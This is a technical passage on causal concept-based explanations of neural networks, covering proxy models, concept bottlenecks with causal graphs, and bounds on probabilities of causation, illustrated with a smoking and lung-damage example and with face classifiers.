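*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods on the benchmark. One method, the S-Learner, is built much like a concept bottleneck model, with the four opinions as its concepts, and learns to imitate the classifier it is meant to explain. It predicts the effect of an edit by intervening on those concepts. The S-Learner's error was 0.74 for a classifier based on the language model BERT, and adding the human edits to its training data only reduced this to 0.73.

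Causal proxy models had an error of 0.45. A proxy model is a second network that learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs for original reviews and their edited versions. One kind receives the original review plus a symbol for the change, such as "food becomes positive". The other kind reserves part of its inner activity for each concept. To make the food positive, it replaces the food part with the corresponding activity from another review that praises the food.

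Overwriting concepts may have done so badly because the S-Learner has only three values for the food. It can't distinguish a review that calls the soup bland from one that reports food poisoning, while the classifier processes every word. Some of the error may also come from the S-Learner imitating the classifier imperfectly. The result suggests that interventions on concepts can miss a model's response to a changed text, but it comes from comparing two models, so it does not isolate that difference within one.

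Another result in the same paper comes closer. Wu and colleagues tested how well the proxies explain themselves by comparing a proxy's response to replaced inner activity with its response to the edited review. The errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.42 for four types of network, so changing the inside of the model and changing its input gave different results even in networks trained to make the two responses match. Some of the gap may come from edits that altered more than the intended concept.

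The quality of the edits clearly matters. When Wu and colleagues trained the proxies on pairs of separate reviews with matching labels for the other three concepts, the error of the symbol-based proxy for BERT rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Separate reviews can differ in ways that the four concept labels don't capture.

### Faces, and a prediction that shares its name with a fact

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, add a causal model of the concepts themselves. Their framework has three parts. A structural causal model describes how concepts such as age and gray hair depend on one another. A generator produces an image x from the concepts z and from w, which stands for everything else in the image. The classifier h then makes its prediction, so that

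x = α(z, w) and ŷ = h(x),

where α is the generator and ŷ the prediction.

To explain the prediction for one photograph, the user changes a concept. The causal model gives the probabilities of any further changes, the generator alters the photograph to match, and the classifier runs again. The answer is a *probability of sufficiency*, the probability that the change would have produced a different prediction, given the photograph and the original prediction. Averaging this calculation over many photographs gives an answer for a group.

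Bjøru and colleagues demonstrated this on a classifier that labels celebrities' faces as young or old. They took 1,505 faces without gray hair that the classifier had labeled young. The probability that making the hair gray would change the prediction was 0.318 overall, 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses to faces without them almost never changed the prediction (0.002).

In this experiment, "young" can describe either the person or the classifier's prediction, and Bjøru and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two. The image causes the prediction, whereas a person's real age is usually among the causes of the image. If the people whom the classifier correctly labeled young had been old, it would have labeled them old with a probability of 0.972. For one woman, that probability was only 0.121, so the classifier would most likely still have labeled her young if she had been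 old.

This measure can differ widely from TCAV, as it did for a second classifier, which labels faces as attractive or not. For women classified as unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995. But when the generator added arched eyebrows to young women in this group who lacked them, the prediction changed with a probability of only 0.034. Removing arched eyebrows was more likely to change it (0.085). TCAV counts any shift towards "attractive", however small, while the other measure counts only changes large enough to alter the prediction. Bjøru and colleagues add that TCAV is more easily influenced by concepts that merely occur alongside arched eyebrows.

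These numbers are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a description of the classifiers. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to help decide the direction of the causal arrows, and they chose parts of the causal model by hand. The generator was trained on the same photographs as the classifiers, so it could share their biases. It also had only two age categories, so a face that was nearly old could come out younger after a change unrelated to age. The images of faces with gray hair were of poorer quality than the others, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the changed predictions.

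### What each kind of evidence supports

Explanations often go beyond what the experiments behind them can support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's three levels to match claims to evidence. It is about the inner activity of language models, and its main example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request.

An *observation* that activity in one layer predicts whether the model will refuse shows that refusal can be read from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, because an earlier layer might influence both the activity and the refusal. An *intervention* that replaces the activity and changes how often the model refuses shows that the activity has an effect for the prompts tested. Other parts of the model might have the same effect, and the result may not hold for new kinds of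 prompts. A *counterfactual* result identifies the change in activity that would have made the model refuse a prompt it wrongly answered. The result holds for that run of the model, and extending it to other prompts requires a structural model.

Joshi and colleagues applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, though the count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

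Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as impossible to verify without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a label predictor. The user can rerun the predictor for the same patient with S = 0 and all other values unchanged, but nobody can rerun the patient's life. Claims about the whole model are still difficult to verify. As Wu and colleagues note, a network is a fully observed, deterministic system, but the input that would have existed under other circumstances is missing. Here, the missing input is the file the hospital would have for this woman if she had never smoked.

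### What has to hold

How far an answer reaches depends on five assumptions. The table lists what each of them secures and which claims need it.

| Assumption | What it secures | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit means what its name says | The result is about smoking, and not about something else the unit tracks | Label predictor, if the result uses the concept's name; whole model, if the user overwrites a unit; world |
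| The change touches nothing else | The difference in the result comes from this concept | Whole model; world |
| No side channel | The named concepts carry all of the input's influence on the output | Whole model, if the user overwrites a unit; world, if the concept weights serve as evidence |
| No unmeasured common cause | A difference between groups comes from the concept, and not from something that influences both the concept and the result | Whole model, if the evidence comes from unedited inputs or a generator trained on them; world, unless someone runs an experiment |
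| Values the model has been trained on | The response reflects something the model learned, and not a guess beyond its data | Whole model, if the user overwrites a unit or creates an artificial input; world, if the model's output serves as evidence |

Claims about the label predictor require the fewest assumptions. Stating that changing unit S lowers the output from 0.82 to 0.73 requires none, because this is arithmetic. The result is about smoking only if unit S represents smoking. The label predictor will also return a number for a combination of values it never received in training. That number is calculated correctly but may have little to do with any patient.

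For the whole model, the requirements depend on the method. Someone who edits a review or recolours a bar runs the entire network, so it doesn't matter whether the units represent the concepts they are named after or whether information bypasses them. But the edit must change the intended concept and leave the input realistic. Someone who overwrites a unit doesn't have to edit the input, but has to assume that the encoder would have produced exactly these values for the different patient. Harradon and colleagues warn that activations set by hand may not match any possible input. In the lung example, an encoder that outputs S = 1 for every damaged scan never produces S = 0 together with L = 1, the combination that gave the 0.73.

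Claims about the world also need evidence from outside the network. Even if every unit were named perfectly and there were no side channel, the weight on smoking could still include the effect of asbestos. A randomised experiment would remove the influence of such common causes, but nobody can randomly assign people to decades of smoking. Researchers therefore have to measure the common causes, or argue that none of them matter.

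The meaning of "touches nothing else" is less clear when one concept affects another. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, and note that this may fail if two concepts exclude each other. Bjøru and colleagues let a change in one concept also change the concepts it affects. In their causal model, makeup affects whether a nose looks pointy and whether the eyebrows look arched. Adding makeup to young women whom the second classifier had classified as unattractive changed its prediction with a probability of 0.410 when these features could change too, and 0.353 when they could not.

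## What should happen to the other concepts when one is changed?

The doctor got 0.73 by setting S to 0 and keeping L at 1. But if smoking causes lung damage, L should be able to change as well.

Suppose that setting S to 0 reduces the probability of damaged lungs to 0.2. The output is 0.731 if the lungs are damaged anyway and sigmoid(−3) = 0.047 if they are healthy, so the expected output is

0.2 × 0.731 + 0.8 × 0.047 = 0.18.

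### Direct and total effects

Lung damage is a *mediator* in this example, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Smoking affects the output both through its own weight in the label predictor and through lung damage. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when the mediator stays fixed, here from 0.82 to 0.73. The *total effect* also includes the effect of smoking through the mediator, and it lowers the expected output to 0.18. To compute the total effect, a model needs *propagation*, meaning that a change in one concept alters the concepts that depend on it.

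An auditor may want to know whether an insurer's network gives smokers a higher risk than non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged. The direct effect answers that. A doctor who wants to know what the network would output for patients like hers if they had never smoked needs the total effect. (Whether the average of 0.2 applies to this particular woman, whose lungs are in fact damaged, is a separate question.)

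The size of the direct effect depends on the value at which the mediator is held. For a patient with healthy lungs, removing smoking lowers the risk only from 0.08 to 0.05, because the sigmoid is flatter there. A standard bottleneck holds each mediator at the value the encoder computed, so its answers are direct effects at those values.

Such a model also has no links between its concepts. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) warn in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that this can mislead people. If a network predicts lung cancer from "cough" and "smoker" side by side, a user may conclude that coughing less would lower the risk of cancer.

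### Learning the links during training

In the Causal Concept Graph Models of Dominici and colleagues, the label is another variable alongside the concepts, and any variable may depend on any other. This creates a difficulty during training because if smoking and the lungs can each depend on the other, neither can be computed first.

To avoid loops, the network gives every variable a duplicate. The encoder turns the input into a set of hidden factors uᵢ for each variable, which correspond to the unobserved factors in a structural causal model. In practice, these are two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", as in a concept embedding model. The network makes a first estimate v′ᵢ of the variable from uᵢ alone. It then computes the final value vᵢ from uᵢ and the first estimates of all the other variables, each multiplied by a weight. The first estimate of smoking can therefore contribute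 to the final value for the lungs, and the first estimate for the lungs to the final value for smoking, without creating a loop.

The weights show which variable depends on which. Training starts them from the data, using how uncertain one label remains when another is known, a quantity that can differ between the two directions. Weights below a learned threshold become zero, and a penalty discourages loops among the rest:

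trace((I + (β/k)B)ᵏ) − k,

where k is the number of variables, B holds the squared weights, I is the identity matrix and β is a constant. Multiplying the matrix by itself follows the arrows one step further each time, and its diagonal reveals any path that returns to its starting point. Without loops the penalty is zero. During training, the true labels also replace the first estimates, so the second stage learns to work with values that someone has set.

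Once the graph has no loops, the network can compute its variables in order. Suppose the arrows run from smoking (S) to the lungs (L) and from both to the risk. The network computes S from the file, then L from S and the lungs' hidden factors, and finally the risk. When a user sets S to 0, the model sets the weights of all arrows into S to zero. It then recomputes L and the risk using the new value, and the causes of S stay the same.

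How much L changes depends on how much its equation relies on smoking. The hidden factors for the lungs still come from the original scan, which shows damage, so L could remain close to 1. Dominici and colleagues add an optional training term that rewards variables for responding to one another. On pictures of simple shapes, this term raised the average effect of one variable on another from 6.9 to 17.5 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed (from 99.6% to 99.4%). How strongly a change propagates therefore depends partly on a choice made in training, and the right strength cannot be determined from predictive accuracy.

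Adding links between concepts did little harm to accuracy. Dominici and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary network, a concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model on four datasets, which were a small synthetic table, the simple shapes, celebrity faces, and everyday photographs with automatically chosen concepts. They averaged accuracy over the concepts and the label. On the faces, their model scored 78.2% with a learned graph, against 79.0% for the bottleneck model and 79.6% for the ordinary network. On the photographs, it scored 93.3%, against 92.2% and 94.9%.

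The benefit appeared when they disturbed the inputs so that the networks made more mistakes, then supplied true concept values. On the faces, seven corrections raised the linked model's accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 percentage points. The two unlinked models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain, because correcting one of their concepts cannot improve another. However, the corrections started with the concepts that influence the most others in the linked model, and with the worst-predicted concepts in the unlinked models.

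A graph also lets a user cut the path from a cause to the label. The user fixes every variable that the cause influences directly and then changes the cause, which Dominici and colleagues call *blocking*. In their model, this reduced the effect on the label to exactly zero on all four datasets, while 98% to 100% of the effect remained in the standard bottleneck.

Both results follow from how the concepts are connected. In a graph where smoking acts only through the lungs, changing S cannot affect the risk once L is fixed. In a standard bottleneck, each concept connects directly to the label, so all of its effect is direct. The lung network has both kinds of path, so fixing L and changing S would block only the path through the lungs, leaving the drop from 0.82 to 0.73.

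### Starting from a given graph

De Felice and colleagues choose the graph before training. Their encoder also infers hidden factors for each variable, but every variable that has causes in the graph is then a weighted sum of them:

Vᵢ = θᵢ₁V₁ + θᵢ₂V₂ + …, with one term for each direct cause.

A second network computes the weights θ from the variable's hidden factors, so they differ between inputs. This resembles the self-explaining network of 2018 and has a similar consequence for "what if" questions. When a user changes the smoking value in a smoker's file, the model calculates the effect on the lungs with weights computed from the original file.

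"Changing the Intermediate Concepts of Self-Explaining Neural Networks: When the Answers Are Causal Explanations" tests its model on data generated from five published causal networks and on coloured digits, faces, birds and chest x-rays. The comparison included an ordinary network and four kinds of concept model. On the faces, the paper's model reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary network and 71.1% for a bottleneck model with a linear label predictor. When some of the concepts were removed from Asia, a medical dataset, that bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%. The accuracy of the paper's model fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%, because its hidden factors supplied what the missing concepts would have contributed.

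"Changing the Intermediate Concepts of Self-Explaining Neural Networks" includes an experiment on an unfair hiring decision. It adds two invented labels to the faces: "qualified", which depends on whether the person is attractive, and "should be hired", which depends on "qualified" and on having a pointy nose. With "qualified" fixed, the effect of changing "attractive" on the hiring decision was 0.0% in the paper's model. In the linear bottleneck model it was 21.9%, up from 12.3% before "qualified" was fixed.

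As with blocking, the zero was certain in advance because the graph has no direct arrow from "attractive" to "should be hired". The zero also covers only the path through the named concepts. The weights in the hiring equation still come from the photograph, so an attractive face could influence them, and an employer who relied on this test alone could miss that influence.

CREAM, the model by Kalampalikis and colleagues, instead enforces its graph with masks. The designer fills in a table with a 1 wherever information may flow from one concept to another and a 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies its internal connections by masks built from this table, which removes every route the designer has not allowed. Each concept then receives its own hidden factors and those of its parents.

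The *values* of the parents are not in the equation, so overwriting one concept does not by itself change the others. To propagate a change, the network must first reconstruct internal activity that fits the new value and then recompute the concepts that depend on it. In the clothing example, changing "clothes" in this way can change "tops" and, through it, the predicted class.

The table can contain arrows and two-way links, such as those between the colours of different parts of a bird's wing. It can also mark concepts as mutually exclusive, so that raising the probability of one lowers that of the others. Kalampalikis and colleagues say that they use causality only as a guiding analogy and make no causal assumptions. This matters when reading the answers, because some links only reflect what words mean. For example, an item that is not clothing cannot be a top. Passing a change along such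 a link keeps the concepts consistent without describing a cause.

### One patient's scan and an average effect

A causal graph with known probabilities supplies the average effect of a change, such as the 0.2 for lung damage without smoking. It contains nothing about the scan of a particular patient. The encoder's estimate is based on her scan but does not respond to a change in smoking. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, show that combining the two exactly would generally require a model of how likely each possible input is under the intervention. Nobody has the data to train such a model for images, so they use an approximation:

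p(a) ∝ p_encoder(a)^(1−α) × p_graph(a)^α.

Here a is a combination of concept values, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the graph gets. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

For the second lung patient, for example, the encoder's output for damaged lungs was 0.9. If a user sets S to 0, the graph gives 0.2 for damaged lungs. With α = 0.5, the score for "damaged" is √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42 and the score for "healthy" is √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28, which rescale to a 0.6 probability of damage. Averaging the outputs for damaged and healthy lungs gives a risk of 0.46. The encoder alone (α = 0) would give 0.66, and the graph alone (α = 1) would give 0.18.

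The graph's contribution is computed by a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that computes exact probabilities. To intervene on smoking, the program replaces every entry in smoking's probability table with 1, so that its causes no longer affect it, allows only the chosen value, and runs the circuit once. The result is exact only for the graph the circuit is built on. Chen and Zhao assume that the graph is known, that no unobserved common cause links its variables, and that the concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the label.

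They compared their circuit model with five others, including De Felice and colleagues' model, on data from two published causal networks, on pairs of digits and on faces. The models performed similarly on ordinary test data. The circuit model was clearly ahead only on the digit pairs, where the task is to add the two digits, and De Felice and colleagues' model was slightly ahead on the faces.

The models differed widely when Chen and Zhao turned the test images upside down. Average accuracy fell from over 92% to below 20% on the individual digits, and from over 85% to about 50% on the facial attributes. The circuit model was 23% ahead of the next best model after one correction on the digits, and 24% ahead after two corrections on the faces. For these tests they set α to 0.9, so the answer came mostly from the graph.

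This advantage comes largely from how they made the data. In 80% of the pairs, the second digit is the first plus one (with 0 following 9). Once someone supplies the first digit, a model that contains this rule can predict the second correctly most of the time without using the image. The experiment shows that propagation helps when the encoder fails and the graph is right. It does not test whether the model gives the right answer when a user deliberately sets a concept to a false value, and Chen and Zhao leave counterfactual questions to later work.

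The best α also varied with the type of image. It was 0.3 on ordinary images and between 0.7 and 0.9 on images altered to fool the encoder. On upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α approached 1. A "what if" question has no accuracy score to guide the choice of α, yet in the lung example that choice can put the risk anywhere between 0.66 and 0.18.

### Spreading a change by correlation

Some models propagate without any arrows. *Stochastic concept bottleneck models*, which Chen and Zhao use as one of their baselines, treat the logits of all concepts as a multivariate normal distribution. Networks estimate a mean for each concept and a *covariance* for each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together. When a user sets one concept, the model updates the others by conditioning on the new value. For smoking and the lungs, the standard formula is

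new mean of L = old mean of L + (covariance of S and L ÷ variance of S) × (new value of S − old mean of S).

The covariance of S and L is symmetric, so setting the lungs to healthy makes it less likely that the patient smokes, just as setting her to non-smoker makes damaged lungs less likely. In a causal model with an arrow from smoking to the lungs, only the change to smoking would affect the other concept.

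Correlation can also give the wrong answer in the direction the user cares about. Take 100 patients under sixty, with these numbers:

| | Damaged lungs | Healthy lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40 | 10 |
| Non-smokers | 10 | 40 |

One explanation is that smoking damages the lungs of people who would otherwise have stayed healthy. If nothing else links smoking and lung damage, preventing everyone from smoking would lower the rate of lung damage to the rate among non-smokers, 0.2. The expected output after setting S to 0 is then 0.18, as before.

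Another explanation is a common cause. Suppose that 50 of the patients worked with asbestos, that all of them have damaged lungs and that nobody else does. Forty of these workers smoke, compared with ten of the other patients, and smoking does not damage the lungs. The table is the same, but if nobody had smoked, 50 patients would still have damaged lungs, and the average output would be 0.39. The doctor's patient has damaged lungs, so she must have worked with asbestos, and her lungs would still be damaged if she had not smoked. For her the answer is 0.73, and the total effect of smoking equals its direct effect.

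A model that spreads the change according to the proportions in the table lowers the probability of damage to 0.2 and outputs 0.18 under both explanations, which is correct only under the first.

When a user corrects a mistake, the other concepts should change according to their correlation with the corrected one. If the encoder has misread a record and the doctor knows that the patient does not smoke, damaged lungs become less likely, whether smoking causes the damage or the two share a cause. Chen and Zhao motivate causal propagation by noting that knowing a patient smokes should raise the likelihood of lung cancer, but a shared cause would also raise it. Linked models can therefore benefit as much from a correlation as from a cause in experiments that supply true values. The direction of the arrow is essential only when the user is asking about a change, as when a doctor sets a smoker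 to "non-smoker".

Autoregressive bottleneck models fall in between. They predict the concepts in a fixed order, each from the ones before it, so changing one concept can affect only later ones. If this order doesn't follow the causal order, changing an effect can still change the prediction of its cause.

### Where the arrows come from

Experts can draw the graph, as intended for CREAM. Chen and Zhao drew a graph of five attributes by hand for their face experiment. Drawing one becomes laborious with dozens of concepts, and experts may disagree about individual arrows.

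Discovery algorithms search for graphs that fit the data, but when the data include no interventions, an arrow often fits equally well in either direction. In the table of 100 patients, an arrow from smoking to the lungs fits as well as one from the lungs to smoking. The algorithm used by De Felice and colleagues leaves such links undirected. They then give a language model relevant documents and have it choose a direction for each undirected link or discard the link as a spurious correlation. They repeat each query ten times and take the most frequent answer.

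The table below gives the number of incorrect arrows at each stage for data generated from a known graph, where mistakes can be counted. The standard bottleneck column shows the errors in a graph where every concept points to the label and no concepts are linked to each other.

| Published network | Arrows in the true graph | Standard bottleneck | Discovery algorithm | With language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
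| Asia (medical diagnosis) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on the cell-signalling network and not at all on the weather network. It could only settle links that the algorithm had left open, so other errors remained. These networks are well-known benchmarks, the oldest dating from 1988, and the language model's training data may have included their graphs. A hospital with a new clinical question should expect more mistakes than the last column shows.

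Removing a wrong arrow can make a clear difference. In the coloured-digit dataset, all odd digits were green in the training images, and all even digits were green in the test images. The discovery algorithm drew an arrow between colour and whether a digit is odd or even, and the language model removed it. All the models failed on the test images at first, because their encoders had picked up the colour pattern. When De Felice and colleagues supplied the true digit, their model's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model they tested.

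DiConStruct, an earlier method, produces a causal graph for an already trained ordinary network. It uses a second model that imitates the network's predictions and links them to concepts. De Felice and colleagues object that DiConStruct uses only observational data, which are not enough to determine the graph, and that its outputs may differ from those of the network it explains. Dominici and colleagues add that two models can make the same predictions but compute them differently. The arrows in DiConStruct's graph may therefore not accurately describe either the patients or the original network.

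Predictive accuracy is a poor check on the arrows in a causal graph. Dominici and colleagues built a dataset of squares and hearts in which a heart on the right is always large and a heart at the top is always red. A discovery algorithm recovered these rules. When their model learned its own graph instead, it reversed one link and made shape depend on size. The model was over 99% accurate with either graph, presumably because the picture shows the size and shape anyway. But if a user turns a heart into a square, both size and colour can change in the correct graph, while only colour can change in the learned one.

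Nobody knows the true graph for the faces. With the graph from the discovery algorithm, the model predicts "attractive" from "wearing lipstick". With its own learned graph, it predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive". The two versions differ in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. In an example from Dominici and colleagues, switching on "wearing lipstick" for one face also switches on "attractive" and "heavy makeup". Under the learned graph, the same change would leave "attractive" as it was. Each result correctly describes the model that produced it, but at most one can also describe how people judge faces.

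In the lung example, if the arrow is reversed or left out, setting S to 0 no longer affects the lungs, and the model outputs 0.73 when the total effect would give 0.18. Drawing an arrow between two concepts that only share a common cause produces the opposite error, 0.18 instead of 0.73 for the patient who worked with asbestos. A doctor who is unsure about the arrow can run the model with and without it and report both numbers. If her hospital follows up every patient whose risk is above 0.5, the two numbers lead to different decisions, and she needs evidence about what smoking does to the lungs before she can use either.

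## When does a counterfactual question have a single answer?

Suppose the doctor finds good evidence that smoking damages lungs and that no common cause links the two. The average effect of smoking then gives an expected output of 0.18, because 20% of non-smokers have damaged lungs. But the doctor is asking about a woman who smoked and has damaged lungs. The damage is evidence about her, since she may be one of the people whose lungs would have been damaged even if they hadn't smoked.

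### Inferring, changing, recomputing

Pearl's procedure for using such evidence has three steps. *Abduction* infers the unobserved factors from what happened in the case, *action* changes the variable in question, and *prediction* uses the inferred factors to recompute whatever depends on that variable. Answering an interventional question does not require abduction. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) applies the three-step procedure to the outputs of algorithms.

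The procedure needs an equation for the lungs. Suppose it is

L = (S and U₁) or U₂,

where U₁ = 1 for people whose lungs smoking would damage, and U₂ = 1 for people whose lungs something else damages. Among patients under sixty, 70% have U₁ = 1 and 20% have U₂ = 1, independently of each other and of whether they smoke. Damaged lungs then occur in 20% of non-smokers and in 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 76% of smokers.

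Abduction starts from the fact that the patient smokes and has damaged lungs. This rules out one of the four combinations of factors and makes the others more likely.

| U₁ | U₂ | Share of all smokers | Probability for this patient | Her lungs if she had not smoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | healthy |
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.74 | healthy |
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | damaged |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | damaged |

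The action sets S to 0, which reduces the equation to L = U₂. Her lungs would therefore still be damaged with a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.76 = 0.263, and the expected output is

0.263 × 0.731 + 0.737 × 0.047 = 0.23.

This is somewhat higher than the 0.18 for patients in general, because damaged lungs make it more likely that she has U₂ = 1.

### The same data, another mechanism

The doctor's records contain the 76% and the 20%, but not the equation, and other equations fit the records equally well. To find out how much the answer can vary, we can sort people into four types by how their lungs would turn out with and without smoking. Both columns of numbers below reproduce the records exactly.

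| Type of person | Equation above | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged lungs either way | 0.20 | 0 |
| Damaged lungs only if they smoke | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Damaged lungs only if they don't smoke | 0 | 0.20 |
| Healthy lungs either way | 0.24 | 0.04 |

In the last column, nobody's lungs would be damaged both with and without smoking. The patient's lungs would therefore have stayed healthy without smoking, and the output would have been 0.05. Mixtures of the two columns also fit the records, so the probability that her lungs would still be damaged without smoking can be anywhere from 0 to 0.26, and the expected output can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23.

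More patients would not narrow this range, and neither would a randomised trial of smoking, which would only yield the 76% and the 20% again. The range exists because we can observe each person's lungs with smoking or without it, but never both, so we don't know how the two outcomes are paired within each person.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, give a general formula. They define the *probability of necessity* (PN) as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. If there is no common cause, and p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the outcome with and without the cause, then

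max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁.

For the lungs, this puts PN between 0.74 (0.56 ÷ 0.76) and 1. This is the same range as before, but stated for healthy lungs instead of damaged ones. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without stronger assumptions.

One such assumption is *monotonicity*, which epidemiologists call "no prevention" and which means that the cause never protects anyone from the outcome. It rules out people whose lungs suffer only if they don't smoke, so PN takes its lowest value, 0.74. The assumption is easy to accept for smoking and lungs, but it would fail for the hypothetical drug of Bareinboim and colleagues, which saved some people and killed others.

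If the cause and the outcome share no common cause, PN is at least 1 − p₀/p₁, so it exceeds one half whenever the outcome is more than twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility. They consider it a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because the true PN can be higher than the bound.

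If common causes are possible, the patient files alone leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1. Under monotonicity, Tian and Pearl can correct for a common cause if they also know how often the outcome would occur if nobody were exposed. They add

(p₀ − rate if nobody were exposed) ÷ share of people with both cause and outcome

to the value that would hold without a common cause. The 100 patients in the asbestos story, where smoking did no damage, provide a check. There p₁ was 0.8 and p₀ was 0.2, which would give a PN of 0.75. Half of the patients would have had damaged lungs if nobody had smoked, and 40% both smoked and had damaged lungs, so the correction is (0.2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = −0.75. PN is therefore zero, as it should be.

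For the doctor's patient, each assumption shortens the range:

| What the doctor knows | Probability that the lungs would still be damaged | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| The patient files, but nothing about common causes | 0 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.73 |
| Also that smoking and lung damage have no common cause | 0 to 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Also that smoking never protects anyone's lungs | 0.26 | 0.23 |

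### Narrowing the range with other measurements

A doctor unwilling to assume monotonicity can measure another variable instead. Suppose half of smokers and half of non-smokers carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 96% of smokers and 36% of non-smokers have damaged lungs. Among non-carriers, 56% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers do. The overall rates are still 76% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers.

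For carriers, the two percentages add up to 132%, so at least 32% of carriers must have damaged lungs either way. If the patient is a carrier, the probability that her lungs would still be damaged is between 0.32 ÷ 0.96 = 0.33 and 0.36 ÷ 0.96 = 0.38, and the expected output is between 0.28 and 0.30. Data on the gene narrows the range even if she hasn't been tested, because it shows that at least 16% of all patients must have damaged lungs either way. This raises the lower bound on her probability from 0.05 to 0.19.

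*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) turns this reasoning into an optimisation problem. A program covers every possible type of person and finds the smallest and largest probability that agree with all the measured frequencies. The extra variables must not be effects of the cause under study, although a separate version of the method can use mediators. The extra variables can come from different studies. For example, one hospital may have measured a gene and another asbestos exposure. In simulations, the bounds were consistently narrower than Tian and Pearl's.

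Software that answers counterfactual questions should therefore be able to return a range. In Bjøru and colleagues' framework, only a fully specified causal model gives exact counterfactuals, and a less complete one may give intervals. *CAFE* (2026) describes a model that predicts a probability distribution for the counterfactual outcome. In the examples shown, the distribution is narrow when the data and the causal structure determine the outcome, and spread out when causal models that fit the same data give different outcomes.

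### Smiles and cheekbones

In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which kinds of network avoid the problem. Their "model" includes equations for how a person's features arise and an equation for how those features and other factors produce the photograph, as well as the classifier that makes the prediction.

A class of such models is *causally interpretable* with respect to a question if any two models in the class that agree on all observational data (the joint distribution of features, photographs and predictions) also give the same answer to the question. The questions have the form "Given this photograph, what would the prediction have been if the person had not smiled?"

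Hwang and colleagues' main example is a classifier that labels a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. Smiling can raise the cheekbones, so the answer to a counterfactual question about smiling depends on whether the cheekbones would have been high. They give two equations for the cheekbones, each with a pair of independent unobserved factors, E₁ and E₂.

| | Separate factors | Shared factor |
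|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones when smiling | if E₂ = 1 | if E₂ = 1 |
| High cheekbones when not smiling | if E₁ = 1 | if E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 1 |
| Probabilities of E₁ and E₂ | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Rate among people who smile | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rate among people who don't | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones, abduction gives E₂ = 1 under either equation. With separate factors, this gives no information about E₁, so if he had not smiled, he would have had high cheekbones with a probability of 0.3. With the shared factor, one of the two conditions for high cheekbones is already met, so the probability is 0.5. Without the smile, the classifier's label would have depended only on his cheekbones, so these are also the probabilities that it would still have labelled him attractive. Tian and Pearl's formula gives a range of 0 to 0.5 for these rates, so the shared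 factor gives the highest possible answer.

Networks that predict directly from pixels can differ even more in their answers. Hwang and colleagues compare a classifier whose output follows the smile with one whose output follows an unobserved factor that produces the smile and also affects the photograph. The two outputs are identical on every photograph. If an intervention removes the smile but leaves the factor unchanged, only the first classifier's output changes. They prove that the class of all such pixel-based models is never causally interpretable, whichever features the intervention changes.

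### Which concepts the predictor may use

Hwang and colleagues prove that a class of models that predict from features is causally interpretable with respect to a question if and only if every feature the predictor uses is either one the question changes or a *non-descendant* of the changed features. A non-descendant is a feature that the changed features do not influence, directly or through others. For a question about smiling, the predictor can therefore use the smile and the person's gender, but not the cheekbones.

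Applying the rule requires knowing what the changed feature influences, but not the rest of the causal graph. Any list of questions also has a single largest set of permitted features. To find it, the designer works out which features are permitted for each question and keeps those permitted for all of them. For example, the set could include age and hair colour as well as smile and gender, because smiling affects neither age nor hair colour.

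Under the rule, some questions about the full lung network also have a single answer. For "What if her lungs were healthy?", the answer is 0.08, provided that lung damage influences neither smoking nor age. For "What if she had not smoked and her lungs were damaged all the same?", the answer is 0.73, the number the doctor got by overwriting S. This question has a single answer because it sets both concepts, so the causal model isn't needed to work out either one. Only "What if she had not smoked?", with the lungs free to change, has no single answer.

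When the rule holds, the answer follows from a formula:

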